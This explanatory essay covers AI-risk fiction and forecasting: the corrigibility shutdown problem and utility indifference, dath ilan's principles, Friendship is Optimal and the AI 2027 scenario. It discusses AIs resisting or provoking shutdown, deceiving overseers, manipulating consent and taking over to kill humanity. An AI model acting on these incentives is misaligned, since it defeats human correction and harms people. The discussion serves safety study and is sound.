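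The two main authors each contributed a fictional world. According to a reader's account in *ProjectLawful.com: Eliezer's latest story, past 1M words*, lintamande had already written many stories in her version of Golarion, the setting of the role-playing game Pathfinder. Yudkowsky had introduced his world, dath ilan, in an April Fool's Day post. It is an imaginary Earth whose people are unusually good at reasoning and cooperating. In the story, Keltham, a young man from dath ilan, dies in a plane crash and wakes up in Cheliax, a Golarion country run by Hell. He starts teaching the locals science while they hide from him what kind of country it is.

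Glowfic can test an idea because a co-author may control the characters who hear it. A novelist can write an audience that finds a lecture convincing, but in a glowfic the pupils can misunderstand, ask for an example or turn the lesson against the teacher, and the lecturer's author has to respond in the next post. However, a co-author is also trying to write a good story, and may let a weak argument pass if the scene works.

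The list of principles met little challenge within the story. Yudkowsky wrote it in one afternoon as a single tag of 2,169 words. The serious objections came from researchers outside the story, many of whom already knew the technical problem behind the list.

### The shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave that problem its standard form. Yudkowsky co-wrote it with three others, and MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced its first release in October 2014, so the mathematics came more than seven years before the fictional list. The paper defines a corrigible AI as one that accepts correction and shutdown, avoids deceiving or manipulating its programmers, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and makes sure that any new agents it builds are correctable too.

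They then studied a much smaller case, in which the only correction is a shutdown button. The AI takes one action, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the AI takes a second action. A utility function, which gives every outcome a score, determines what the AI prefers. The programmers have two of them. Uₙ is their first attempt at describing the AI's normal goal, and it may contain mistakes. Uₛ rewards shutting down. The simplest way to combine them is

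- U = Uₙ if nobody presses the button
- U = Uₛ if somebody does

Soares and colleagues wanted a U that would meet five conditions:

1. The AI shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues Uₙ.

Simply combining a reward for normal work with a reward for shutting down fails. Suppose normal work is worth 10 points and shutting down is worth 3. The AI would then give up some points to keep the programmers away from the shutdown button. If shutting down is worth 20 points, the AI has an incentive to get the button pressed, and if it cannot reach the button, it might do something alarming to make the programmers press it.

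Armstrong's remedy, called utility indifference, adds a correction f to the AI's score whenever somebody presses the button:

f(a) = E[Uₙ | no press, a] − E[Uₛ | press, a]

Here a is the AI's first action and E is the expected value. In the example f is 10 − 3 = 7, so shutting down is worth 3 + 7 = 10, the same as working. The AI no longer gains by accepting a loss to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down on command, because f is fixed before it chooses its second action.

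This fails condition 4. For example, an AI writing software for construction machines might save a little time by leaving out their stop command, which would raise the value of normal work from 10 to 11. The machines would then keep running after a shutdown, and Uₛ would drop from 3 to −1,000. But the correction would grow to 11 + 1,000 = 1,011, so the AI would expect 11 points whether or not anybody pressed the button. It would therefore leave out the stop command for even a tiny saving before shutdown, however much harm the machines would do afterwards.

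The correction also rewards the AI for arranging to have the button pressed when it is unlucky. In the paper's example, the AI gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. But the AI could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the "no press" case is worth 10 points, and the correction makes the "press" case worth 10 as well. The AI therefore builds the arm, because doing so guarantees it 10 points however the coin lands.

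Soares and colleagues knew of no function that met all five conditions. They wanted an AI that never had an incentive to mislead its programmers, and they advised against simply adding penalties for bad behaviour. If an AI would gain by misleading its programmers but loses points for "deception", it has a reason to look for ways of misleading them that the definition doesn't cover.

### Principles for a limited AI

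In the story, a dath ilani research project called the Basement of the World works on advanced AI. Its researchers think it unwise to build a limited AI just in case, but wise to have the theory ready for an emergency. They call such an AI "the Thing". *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reprints the passage with added headings that divide it into sixteen principles. Some are moral or organisational. For instance, the Thing should not be conscious, and human operators should do any vital thinking they can manage themselves. Four other principles show how the list relates to the paper.

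"Taskishness" means giving the Thing a job with limits on time, space, knowledge and effort. The example is an enchanted broom told to fill a cauldron. The broom has a reason to keep fetching water until the workshop floods, unless its owner says how long the cauldron has to stay full and that a 99.9% chance of its being full is as good as 99.99%. These limits address Bostrom's worry about a machine that endlessly recounts its million paperclips. They also apply to the Thing's own reasoning, so a search for a strategy might end after five minutes.

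Under a "low impact" rule, an AI must find a solution that changes little apart from what the task requires. This would also protect the workshop, since there are many ways to fill a cauldron without causing a flood. The passage notes that low impact is hard to define. An AI that minimised its impact as far as possible might cure a patient's cancer and then make sure the patient died, because a cured person goes on to affect the world.

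Under "abortability", every plan and machine that the Thing produces needs its own off-switch, because switching off one broom is not much use if it has already enchanted others. This is condition 4 of the shutdown problem, and the story treats the rest of that problem as solved. Building a system that lets people press its off-switch but doesn't try to make them press it presents "no challenge at all" to dath ilan. The 2015 paper could not show how to build such a system, and the story doesn't either, so readers get only the requirements that come after a solution.

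"Behaviorism," the oddest of the four, means that the Thing should not model other minds in detail, including those of its operators. Yudkowsky's reason is that an AI might imagine hostile aliens who have trapped it in a simulation and will punish it unless it manipulates the people outside. If the Thing never thinks about such minds, they cannot blackmail it.

Unlike the others, the last principle on the list concerns whether an AI could understand corrigibility as one general idea, well enough to come up with the principles its builders had forgotten. Nobody in the Basement would try to build such an AI in a hurry. The other fifteen principles are stopgaps. They resemble the extra restrictions that the paper warned against, although several limit how hard the Thing searches instead of penalising what it finds.

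### The challenge on LessWrong

Before publishing the tag, Yudkowsky posted *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* and invited readers to write a better one. Some had said that other people could have written his recent list of reasons to expect disaster from AI, and he wanted to see them try. He believed he had invented every principle of this kind except "myopia" and Jessica Taylor's "quantilization", in which an AI picks at random from its better options instead of taking the best one. He said he had already written up some of the items more seriously elsewhere, so some of the story's ideas predate it.

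Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, produced a fifteen-point list in about forty minutes. A commenter called it the best so far. Kulveit readily accepted that Yudkowsky was better than anyone at writing glowfic about alignment, but disputed that nobody else could come up with such principles. *Jan Kulveit's Corrigibility Thoughts Distilled* later expanded the comment.

One of Kulveit's ideas was an AI whose final goal is to stop existing, and whose simplest way of reaching that goal includes doing its task. In the comments, one reader objected that a powerful AI like this might destroy the world so that nobody could ever rebuild it. Another defended the idea by comparing the AI to a good teacher, who works towards the day when the pupils no longer need one. The comparison does not answer the objection, since a good teacher cares about the pupils and an AI that wants only to stop existing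 need not. Still, the glowfic format is supposed to produce exchanges like this.

Christiano thought it was a mistake to write a list of the parts of corrigibility. He asked readers to imagine that he breaks a valuable vase while cleaning someone's house. He could tell the owner, clean up without mentioning it, make a feeble attempt to hide the evidence, or buy an identical vase and support the deception with elaborate lies. The owner's rating falls across the first three options, then jumps for the fourth because the owner never notices anything wrong. High ratings therefore come from either keeping people informed or deceiving them completely, with a gap of badly rated behaviour in between. Christiano argued that this gap makes corrigibility a natural category, which a system might learn without a long list.

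A commenter asked how the gap would keep a powerful AI on the right side of it. Christiano did not claim that it would, and he thought that neither relying on a measured buffer between the two kinds of behaviour nor hoping that training would settle on the good side worked robustly. His example still explains why several different good behaviours belong together, which the list leaves out.

### From the story back to research

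The clearest case of the story influencing research is the work of Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI. Harms read the 2015 paper around the time it came out and concluded that corrigibility was hard and perhaps impossible. Reading *Project Lawful* in 2023 made him think about it again. He later found an essay by Christiano that was close to his own developing view, so the story was not the only influence on his work. Harms has described all this in print, and his review of earlier work discusses the story's list item by item.

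Harms mostly took the list's last principle, which dath ilan would not attempt in a hurry. *0. CAST* (short for "corrigibility as singular target") argues that corrigibility should be an AI's only goal, because an AI that also had other goals might resist correction to protect them. Obedience, caution, openness and a willingness to be switched off would all follow from corrigibility, a fairly simple idea that Harms doubts anyone can assemble from separate rules. An AI that was almost corrigible might help its makers fix what was wrong with it.

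Harms also found a conflict between two principles on the list. "Conceptual legibility", which he admired and adopted, requires the Thing to think in terms that its operators understand. To do that, it has to know something about how they think, which "behaviorism" forbids. An AI with no model of its operators could not distinguish an order to shut down from a remark about how to respond to one. Harms seems right. A ban on modelling only enemies might survive his objection, but Yudkowsky wanted a wider ban, partly to keep the AI from plotting against its operators.

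Harms's theory has problems too. He proposed a mathematical measure of corrigibility in 2024 and has since added a note to *0. CAST* saying that the measure "failed catastrophically". *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* disputes the hope that nearly corrigible AIs would drift towards full corrigibility. It compares a corrigible agent to a person who always follows moral rules, even when breaking one would do more good. Such a person must never become fully confident in certain parts of their own reasoning, but must become confident about everything else as usual. That is possible in principle but would be hard to build into a general reasoner. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) nevertheless recommends the approach for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind current AI products. Harms does not regard it as safe. According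 to Wilbin's summary, he thinks the world should stop racing to build superintelligence and that CAST is a risky plan to use if it doesn't.

Other technical work resembles the list but shows no sign of having come from it. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi combines five utility functions, for deference, keeping the off-switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and a bounded reward for the task. They form a strict order of priority, so no amount of success at the task can make up for a loss of deference. Nayebi proves that this solves the off-switch game, a simple model in which a person may turn a machine off. The low-impact and bounded-reward functions resemble dath ilan's principles, but researchers were discussing both ideas well before 2022. The proof assumes an agent that already has all five functions, and neither the proof nor the story explains how to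 train a model to have them.

### Friendship is Optimal

*Friendship is Optimal* (2012), a *My Little Pony* fan fiction by a writer called Iceman, features an AI with an unlimited job, unlike Yudkowsky's Thing, which does a small job and stops. Hanna, the head of a games studio, builds the AI, CelestAI, to run an online game set in Equestria, the ponies' home. She gives it the goal of satisfying human values "through friendship and ponies", and it does most of this well. CelestAI soon learns to upload people's minds and offers everyone a permanent life in Equestria as a pony.

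Most of those who accept are happy. CelestAI works out what each of them cares about and builds a life around it, with friends who suit them and problems worth solving. Hanna has also forbidden it to upload people without their consent. It obeys, but becomes extremely good at getting people to agree. As people leave, towns empty and services fail, so those who refused have less and less reason to stay. In the end CelestAI turns the Earth into computing hardware and spreads through space, destroying alien civilisations that do not fit its definition of "human".

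This is an unusual kind of outer misalignment. Hanna succeeded at what alignment researchers consider the hard part, since CelestAI understands human values and acts on them. The damage comes from four extra words and one narrow definition. Nobody can now change either, whereas coherent extrapolated volition allowed for its own replacement. The consent rule also illustrates the paper's argument about penalties better than anything in the paper. CelestAI wants everyone in Equestria, so when the rule blocks one way of getting them there, it looks for another.

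Yudkowsky had written about a similar near miss in his short story "Failed Utopia #4-2" (2009), in which an AI with a flawed idea of happiness separates men from women and gives each of them an ideal new partner. Iceman came from the same community and asked LessWrong readers for comments on a draft, so the concepts went from alignment writing into fan fiction. People on LessWrong in turn use CelestAI as shorthand when they ask how bad an almost-right AI would be, much as they use Clippy for one that is completely wrong. Quite a few readers have said they would accept CelestAI's offer.

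Those readers have a point against the claim that a goal slightly different from ours would produce a worthless world, since CelestAI's world contains friendship, learning and love. But Iceman chose which part of the goal to get wrong. If Hanna had made an equally small mistake in the word "satisfy", CelestAI might have made everybody feel permanently content without giving them anything to be content about. The story shows that some slightly wrong goals would be tolerable for the people who count as human, but it cannot show what share of them would be.

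Other writers soon set their own stories in this world, which they call the Optimalverse. In Chatoyance's *Caelum Est Conterrens*, whose title means roughly "heaven is terrifying", a woman who uploads discovers that an immortal mind must either grow until it has little in common with the person who arrived or eventually repeat itself. Iceman's original leaves this mostly in the background. The sequels and side stories rarely examine whether CelestAI could win, because its victory is a premise of the setting, as the archailects are in Orion's Arm.

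### Keeping dangerous research secret

Nobody in Iceman's story has the authority to stop Hanna, but dath ilan has an institution for that purpose, the Keepers, an order of people who handle dangerous knowledge. *How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment* collects passages about them. Most things the Keepers bid against don't get done. A Great Screen also hides whole subjects from the public. In Golarion, Keltham notices that he knows none of the standard speculations about superhuman agents, although plenty of people at home could have thought of them. Keeping the subject out of the textbooks must have taken an enormous effort.

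Such a policy limits the number of people who know how to start building the Thing, which makes sense if building it is as dangerous as the Basement believes. A published insight helps careless developers as much as careful ones, and nobody can take it back.

Yudkowsky has a character raise the obvious objection that corrupt Keepers could steer all of Civilization. Dath ilan holds a yearly festival where citizens practise overthrowing their government. This prepares them well to remove rulers whose misconduct they can see, but they can't rebel against a research programme they have never heard of. Inspectors from outside the order would help more, provided the Keepers didn't choose them.

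Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. Yudkowsky's own list drew several good objections because he posted it where Christiano, Kulveit and Harms could read it. Behind the Great Screen, only the Basement's staff could have objected. A defender could reply that the Basement employs many of the best minds on the planet, and they can criticise each other. MIRI tried something similar on a far smaller scale in 2018, when it stopped publishing most of its new research by default. Two years later it reported that the main lines of that work had largely failed. Outsiders could not tell whether openness would have exposed the problems sooner. MIRI's policy predates *Project Lawful*, so the story cannot have inspired it.

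Dath ilan's unity is the hardest thing to copy, because the Keepers have no foreign rivals. The United States made the design of nuclear weapons secret by law in 1946, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 with the help of spies. Secrecy might still be worthwhile if it delayed rivals by a few years, and governments can monitor chip factories more easily than ideas. But people can also notice that a hidden idea is missing. Keltham begins to suspect this because the idea would have been so easy to think of.

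## Scenario writing and role-play as forecasting

Yudkowsky's principles drew their best objections after he posted them publicly. A year earlier, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, had sought that kind of criticism for stories about the real future. They asked people to write "vignettes", short, concrete histories of how AI might develop, and to look for mistakes in each other's.

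### Vignettes and "What 2026 looks like"

The plan for Kokotajlo's *Vignettes workshop* (2021) was for participants to write a plausible history, then read the others and question their weak points, for example by asking, "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" In AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), the writers then revise and ask for more comments until nobody objects that the story is unrealistic. These critics asked whether the real world would behave as the story described, whereas reviewers on Orion's Arm ask whether an entry fits the setting. The critics' question is more useful for forecasting, but nobody could check the answer in 2021, and critics may also stop objecting because they are tired.

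The organisers of two small workshops wanted to find out whether abstract views about AI, especially about extinction or safety, would still seem plausible when written as a sequence of events. They kept a collection of the results. In a vignette by Katja Grace, a hand-sized disk called Pepi appears in 2025. It watches and listens to everything around its owner, recommends an omelette, and suggests mentioning the positives before criticising someone.

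Kokotajlo himself wrote the best-known vignette, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021). He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that took the first as fact, and continued this way to 2026. He pointed out that authors usually know how a story will end and arrange events to get there, whereas reality "isn't trying to entertain anyone". He often had to keep something implausible because he could think of nothing better. He also challenged anyone who later held his errors against him to produce an equally detailed scenario from 2021. That is fair as a point about effort, but the lack of other attempts does not make a forecast more accurate.

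The story stops just before its most contentious part, an AI takeover in 2027. Kokotajlo explained in a later comment that his draft for that year was unfinished. He had found the takeover confusing to write, so he posted the earlier years first. He suspected that many readers who expected decades of gradual progress had agreed with the story without noticing that it was leading to a takeover.

### The worldbuilding contest and Intelligence Rising

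In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, offered $100,000 in prizes for worldbuilding. Entrants, alone or in teams, had to describe a 2045 in which artificial general intelligence had existed for at least five years, there had been no major war or other global catastrophe, and the future looked bright. Each entry consisted of a timeline, two short stories about a day in someone's life, answers to set questions, and a piece of art or other media.

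The institute wanted hopeful futures that people could aim for. Its rules fixed the ending in advance, so entrants had to work backward from it, which Kokotajlo had tried to avoid. They could explain how people had solved alignment but could not conclude that people would fail. An entry might contain a policy worth examining, but even a hundred hopeful entries would not be evidence that the future will go well.

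Intelligence Rising is a role-play game with no predetermined ending. Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, developed it with colleagues including Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox. Players act as leaders of governments and technology companies. They choose policies, invest in research and make deals, and a facilitator decides what happens as a result. The designers use the game to explore possible futures and to give decision-makers practice.

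In 2024 the designers published facilitators' observations from 43 games. Races to build AI made the simulated world less stable. Players reached international agreements but had trouble making them last, and cybersecurity mattered a great deal. Some of this comes from the design, since a game with rival teams tends to produce rivalry. The fragile agreements are more informative, because players had to find their own ways of breaking them.

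### How the authors made AI 2027

*AI 2027* combined role-play with Kokotajlo's method of writing forward. Kokotajlo had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI before he left and founded the AI Futures Project. His co-author Eli Lifland, a forecaster, told Daniel Filan in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he wrote the first version with a little help from Kokotajlo in early 2024, more than a year before publication. Thomas Larsen joined about six months later, and Romeo Dean worked part-time on computing power and security. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rewrote several drafts. In the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the others credit him with "the fun parts of the text".

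The team wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached the ending. They then discarded that draft and wrote the story again. Hundreds of people reviewed the text.

The team also ran tabletop exercises, in which people role-play a crisis around a table. Each session takes four hours, suits 8 to 14 people and begins in the story's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms its best programmers and China has stolen a copy. Players have included researchers from the main AI companies, congressional staffers and journalists. The team's own counts of the exercises that informed the scenario range from "more than a dozen" to about 25, and the team has now run over 30.

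The sessions end very differently. The AI does what people intended in only some of them. Some games include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few become a world war. The team chose April 2027 as the start because it was the last point at which the story felt "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The published scenario after that date is therefore one of many paths that the same opening produced.

In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain hands its research over to AIs, which reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. After signs appear that the AIs are misaligned, a whistleblower leaks a memo to *The New York Times*, and a committee from the company and the government votes on whether to slow down. If it votes against slowing down, the AIs gradually take charge of the economy and kill nearly everyone with a bioweapon in 2030. If it votes to slow down, OpenBrain spends a few months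 moving to a safer design, which happens to work.

The authors finished the racing ending first and considered it more likely. They added the other ending partly to show what success might involve and partly because a single ending might make them look too certain. They also tried to write a version in which humanity had much longer to solve alignment, but gave up because they could not find believable politics that would hold the race back for that long. Lifland regards this as something the exercise taught them. The lesson is useful, but it reflects what a few American forecasters found believable, and a diplomat might have found a plausible way to delay the race.

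Lifland also described a problem with always choosing the most likely next event. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, any given month will most likely pass without one, but the chance of at least one over three years is about two in three. A story that follows the most likely course month by month will therefore contain too few of these events. The authors tried to correct for this, and Lifland thinks they should have included more surprises, although critics could easily have attacked each one.

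### What the models support

Five research supplements accompany the story, and by Lifland's account they influenced the plot to different degrees. Dean's figures for computing power came early and went into the text more or less directly. For the AIs' goals, the team listed hypotheses and used the one that seemed most likely. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding and how fast it would improve afterwards came late. The team used them to help space out the milestones, but moving the whole plot by a year or two would have taken too much work.

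The year in *AI 2027*'s title came mainly from Kokotajlo's judgement in 2024, when his median forecast was 2027. By publication his median had moved to 2028. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explained that the team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year and because changing it would be annoying. Other authors expected later dates, and Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

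| In the story | What the authors had behind it |
|---|---|
| AI can do all coding by early 2027 | A model that gave this a substantial chance |
| Superintelligence follows within a year | A model with very wide uncertainty; Lifland's median in 2026 was two years |
| The AIs come to value power and resources for their own sake | One hypothesis from a list, which Lifland remembered rating at perhaps 10–20% |
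| The AIs wait until 2030 to kill people | Little thought about the exact timing |
| Nearly everybody dies | Many of the authors were close to 50% on whether misaligned AI would do this; Lifland is now below it |

Most of the criticism concerned the model of coding. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* uses two methods, one of which extends a trend found by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR records how long coding tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. This length, called the AI's time horizon, was about 14 hours in early 2026. The forecaster has to estimate how quickly it will grow and how long it must become before the AI can replace a company's programmers.

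Lifland thinks each doubling of the horizon will probably come faster than the last. An AI that could manage a hundred-year project would need few new skills for a five-hundred-year one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks requires many. To see how much depends on this, suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time:

5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

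The time horizon becomes infinite after about four years, whether it starts at a second or a day. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes only 1% less time than the one before, it becomes infinite after 500 months, or nearly 42 years. Yudkowsky added up the same kind of series in 1996 to get infinite computing speed. An infinite time horizon is less absurd, since it means only that the AI beats people at tasks of every length.

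The actual model is more elaborate and measures progress in computing power and better algorithms as well as time. But it is equally sensitive, and past data provide little evidence about the crucial percentage. In the original version, Lifland gave a 45% probability to accelerating growth, 45% to steady doubling and 10% to something slower. He later raised the probability of accelerating growth to about 90%. He set the rate of acceleration mostly by judging for himself how hard various jumps would be, and he called the difficulty of setting it one of the method's two biggest limitations.

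The pseudonymous blogger titotal published the best-known critique of this model. Lifland accepted several of its technical points and changed the model, but rejected the argument that such forecasting has little value. FutureSearch, a company that had supplied some of the project's forecasts, also disagreed with the model, and *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* explains why it expected a longer wait. The model's other method starts when AI masters a set of realistic research tasks, each about eight hours' work for a person, and then adds time for the remaining gaps. FutureSearch thought an AI could pass those tests and still be very far from replacing a company's best engineer. Inference Magazine's *AI 2027* also called the assumptions "overly aggressive", though its reviewer felt much closer to the authors than to the average person.

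### Scoring the predictions

Kokotajlo's 2021 story and the early chapters of *AI 2027* contain enough dated predictions to check. Kokotajlo reviewed his predictions from the 2021 story with the editor Clara Collier in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) assesses the newer scenario in detail. Most of the outcomes below come from these two accounts.

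| Written | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | The US and China fight over chips, with export controls, by 2024 | Right, but the controls came in 2022 |
| 2021 | New factories ease the chip shortage in 2024 | Wrong: the factories ran late and the shortage grew |
| 2021 | Nobody trains a substantially bigger model in 2024 | Wrong |
| 2021 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts in 2025 | Happened in 2022, against people who did not know they were playing an AI |
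| 2021 | In 2025, developers make models run longer before answering | Right |
| 2021 | Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots in 2026 | Too low: more than a billion do |
| 2021 | By 2026, rival censorship and propaganda systems divide the internet | Wrong |
| 2025 | AI scores 85% on a standard coding test by mid-2025 | Wrong: the best score was 74.5% |
| 2025 | The leading company earns $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | Slightly low: OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
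| 2025 | The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | Wrong: the lead was 0–2 months |
| 2025 | China begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 | No sign of it: Chinese companies were still competing in late 2026 |

Kokotajlo's record is very good for 2021, when few people expected chatbots to matter this soon. He was better at predicting what AI would be able to do than how developers would get there. He expected them to build AI assistants by training language models on games, but they used mathematics, coding and web research. His worst errors were about politics. In late 2025, traders in a small prediction market, *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026*, were more sceptical than the scenario about nationalisation (the last row), giving it a 13% chance.

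In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in their own grading that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the speed in the scenario. In July, with more data, they raised this to about 75%. The figure depends on how they group the predictions. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, and counting every prediction equally would have given an average of 75% and a median of 84% in February.

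An average can also hide the most important item. The blog Second Thoughts pointed to the 17% figure for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. The authors replied that their estimate for early 2025 had been too high. They had made it before METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. They said uplift had since grown about as fast as they expected, but from a lower starting point. This explanation is reasonable, but the starting point matters in a scenario where faster AI research speeds up further research.

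Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey in which respondents expected a score of 88% on the same coding test by the end of 2025. The actual score was 81%. Respondents also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. The *AI 2027* team's forecasts were not unusually high on either measure.

### The November 2026 update

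Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts away from 2027 and then back toward it. Their *AI Futures Model* (2025), released at the end of that year, put full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

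The largest change came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this as the point when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AIs, even if it could have the best human team in the world. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

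Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on a METR investigation of Anthropic. The Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026) describes how METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. A combined score for Anthropic's models had been rising by about 15 points a year. From October 2025 it rose by about 29 points a year, or 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. By that guess, AI added about 0.7 of the old rate (80% of 0.9), making progress roughly 1.7 times as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this was five months ahead of the scenario.

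This is compatible with the 75% from July because that figure averaged many measures, including coding scores and company valuations. The speed-up matters more to the plot but is less certain. METR's 1.9 could be anything from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. METR concluded that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but removed the supporting evidence from its public report. The 80% figure was explicitly a guess.

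Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the forecasters' model had estimated a less than 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. The forecasters responded by keeping only the model's runs that matched METR's estimate and adding several simpler extrapolations. Most of these extrapolations gave a date between early 2027 and mid-2028. The methods agree fairly well, but several use information from the same company, so they are not independent checks.

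### Readers in government

US Vice President JD Vance is the most senior official known to have read *AI 2027*. In May 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by Kokotajlo, an earlier guest on Douthat's podcast. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it became dangerous. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. The same reasoning leads the fictional committee to disaster in the racing ending. Vance had argued for American leadership in AI at a summit in Paris that February, two months before the scenario appeared, so he may have read it as a story about a rivalry that already worried him.

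According to the AI Futures Project, congressional staffers have played the tabletop exercise, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. This shows that people in government will listen to the authors, but not that the story has changed anyone's decisions.

The same team wrote the clearest proposals to come out of the scenario. In July 2026 they released *AI 2040: Plan A*, which sets out how governments could avoid the earlier story's endings, and in August they published suggestions for American regulation. The November update uses the forecasts to argue for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. That argument depends mostly on the analysis, and a reader could accept METR's estimate and the case for a pause without having heard of OpenBrain. The story supplied the audience and a timetable by which the team could judge the new figures to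 be early.

European scenario writers have used *AI 2027* more loosely. The think tank CFG consulted the *AI 2027* team informally while building its own set of scenarios. Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) took a different approach in *AI Scenarios 2030*, combining six major uncertainties into five contrasting futures with a method it had used in 2023. It left out any new action by the British government so that officials could test a policy in each future and see where it failed. None of the five is the official forecast, so none can be wrong in the way *AI 2027* can.

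### The charge of false precision

Critics worry that dates and decimals make guesswork look like measurement. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warned that planners who use a single scenario are more likely to anchor on it, letting one early estimate shape all their later ones. The title of *AI 2027* made this worse. Lifland said that people focused on the year more than the team had expected, and that some were annoyed to learn it was not the team's median. Journalists also mistook a forecast based on Lifland's assumptions for Kokotajlo's, although the label beside the graph was correct. Every added detail also makes the whole story less likely to come true, as Kokotajlo readily admits.

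One graph shows how misleading the precision could be. Its curve for the growth of AI's time horizon contained an error. By early 2026, real progress was running at 66% of the speed predicted by that curve, but at 104% of the speed predicted by a curve that the model actually produced.

The authors reply that people can find mistakes only in specific claims. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* applies this to policy, arguing that trying to write a plausible story in which a proposal helps reveals serious flaws in many proposals. The team has also paid for criticism, offering $100 for an error and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. Lifland was disappointed that so few people wrote strong alternatives, considering how many had read the original.

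The defence is convincing for the story and the early dates, which outsiders have checked and sometimes corrected. It is weaker for the model, because a casual reader saw a smooth curve and only someone who examined the calculations could find the fault. It hardly applies to the ending, since nobody can check the predictions about the AIs' behaviour in 2030 in time to use the result.

Even a wrong detail can be useful if it is easy to check. In 2021 Kokotajlo predicted that AI companions would play video games with their users by 2026. He told Collier that he had missed how much it costs to have an AI process video and how little extra revenue a company would earn from it. He or any reader of the story could have worked that out in 2021 with a rough calculation.

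## How stories change human judgement of AI risk

Details that make a scenario less likely can also make readers more confident that it will happen. Psychologists measured this effect about forty years before *AI 2027* came out.

### Why extra detail persuades

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who joined anti-nuclear demonstrations as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second option, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

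Tversky and Kahneman tested whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. They asked 119 others to rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, where that reading makes little sense, and 82% still rated the longer one higher. Asking people which statement they would bet on for a chance to win $10 only reduced the error rate to 56%. Expertise in the subject didn't help much either. When doctors ranked a patient's possible symptoms, about nine in ten put an unusual symptom combined with a typical one above the unusual symptom alone.

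The experiments closest to AI scenarios asked people to make forecasts. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance of an event in 1983, while others estimated the chance of the same event together with a possible cause. The researchers had given students a similar task that April.

| Event in 1983 | Added cause | Who answered | Event alone | Event and cause |
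|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 245 students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | A Russian invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |

Adding the invasion more than tripled the average estimate. Adding the oil price made less difference, probably because anyone who imagines a fall in consumption already thinks of prices. In similar problems, a cause or motive raised people's estimates most when it was plausible but they would not have thought of it themselves. Novelists and people who write AI scenarios both look for causes like that.

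Rewording the question makes the error much less common. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, only 25% did. The error rate fell to 11% among students who also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

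### Ten likely steps

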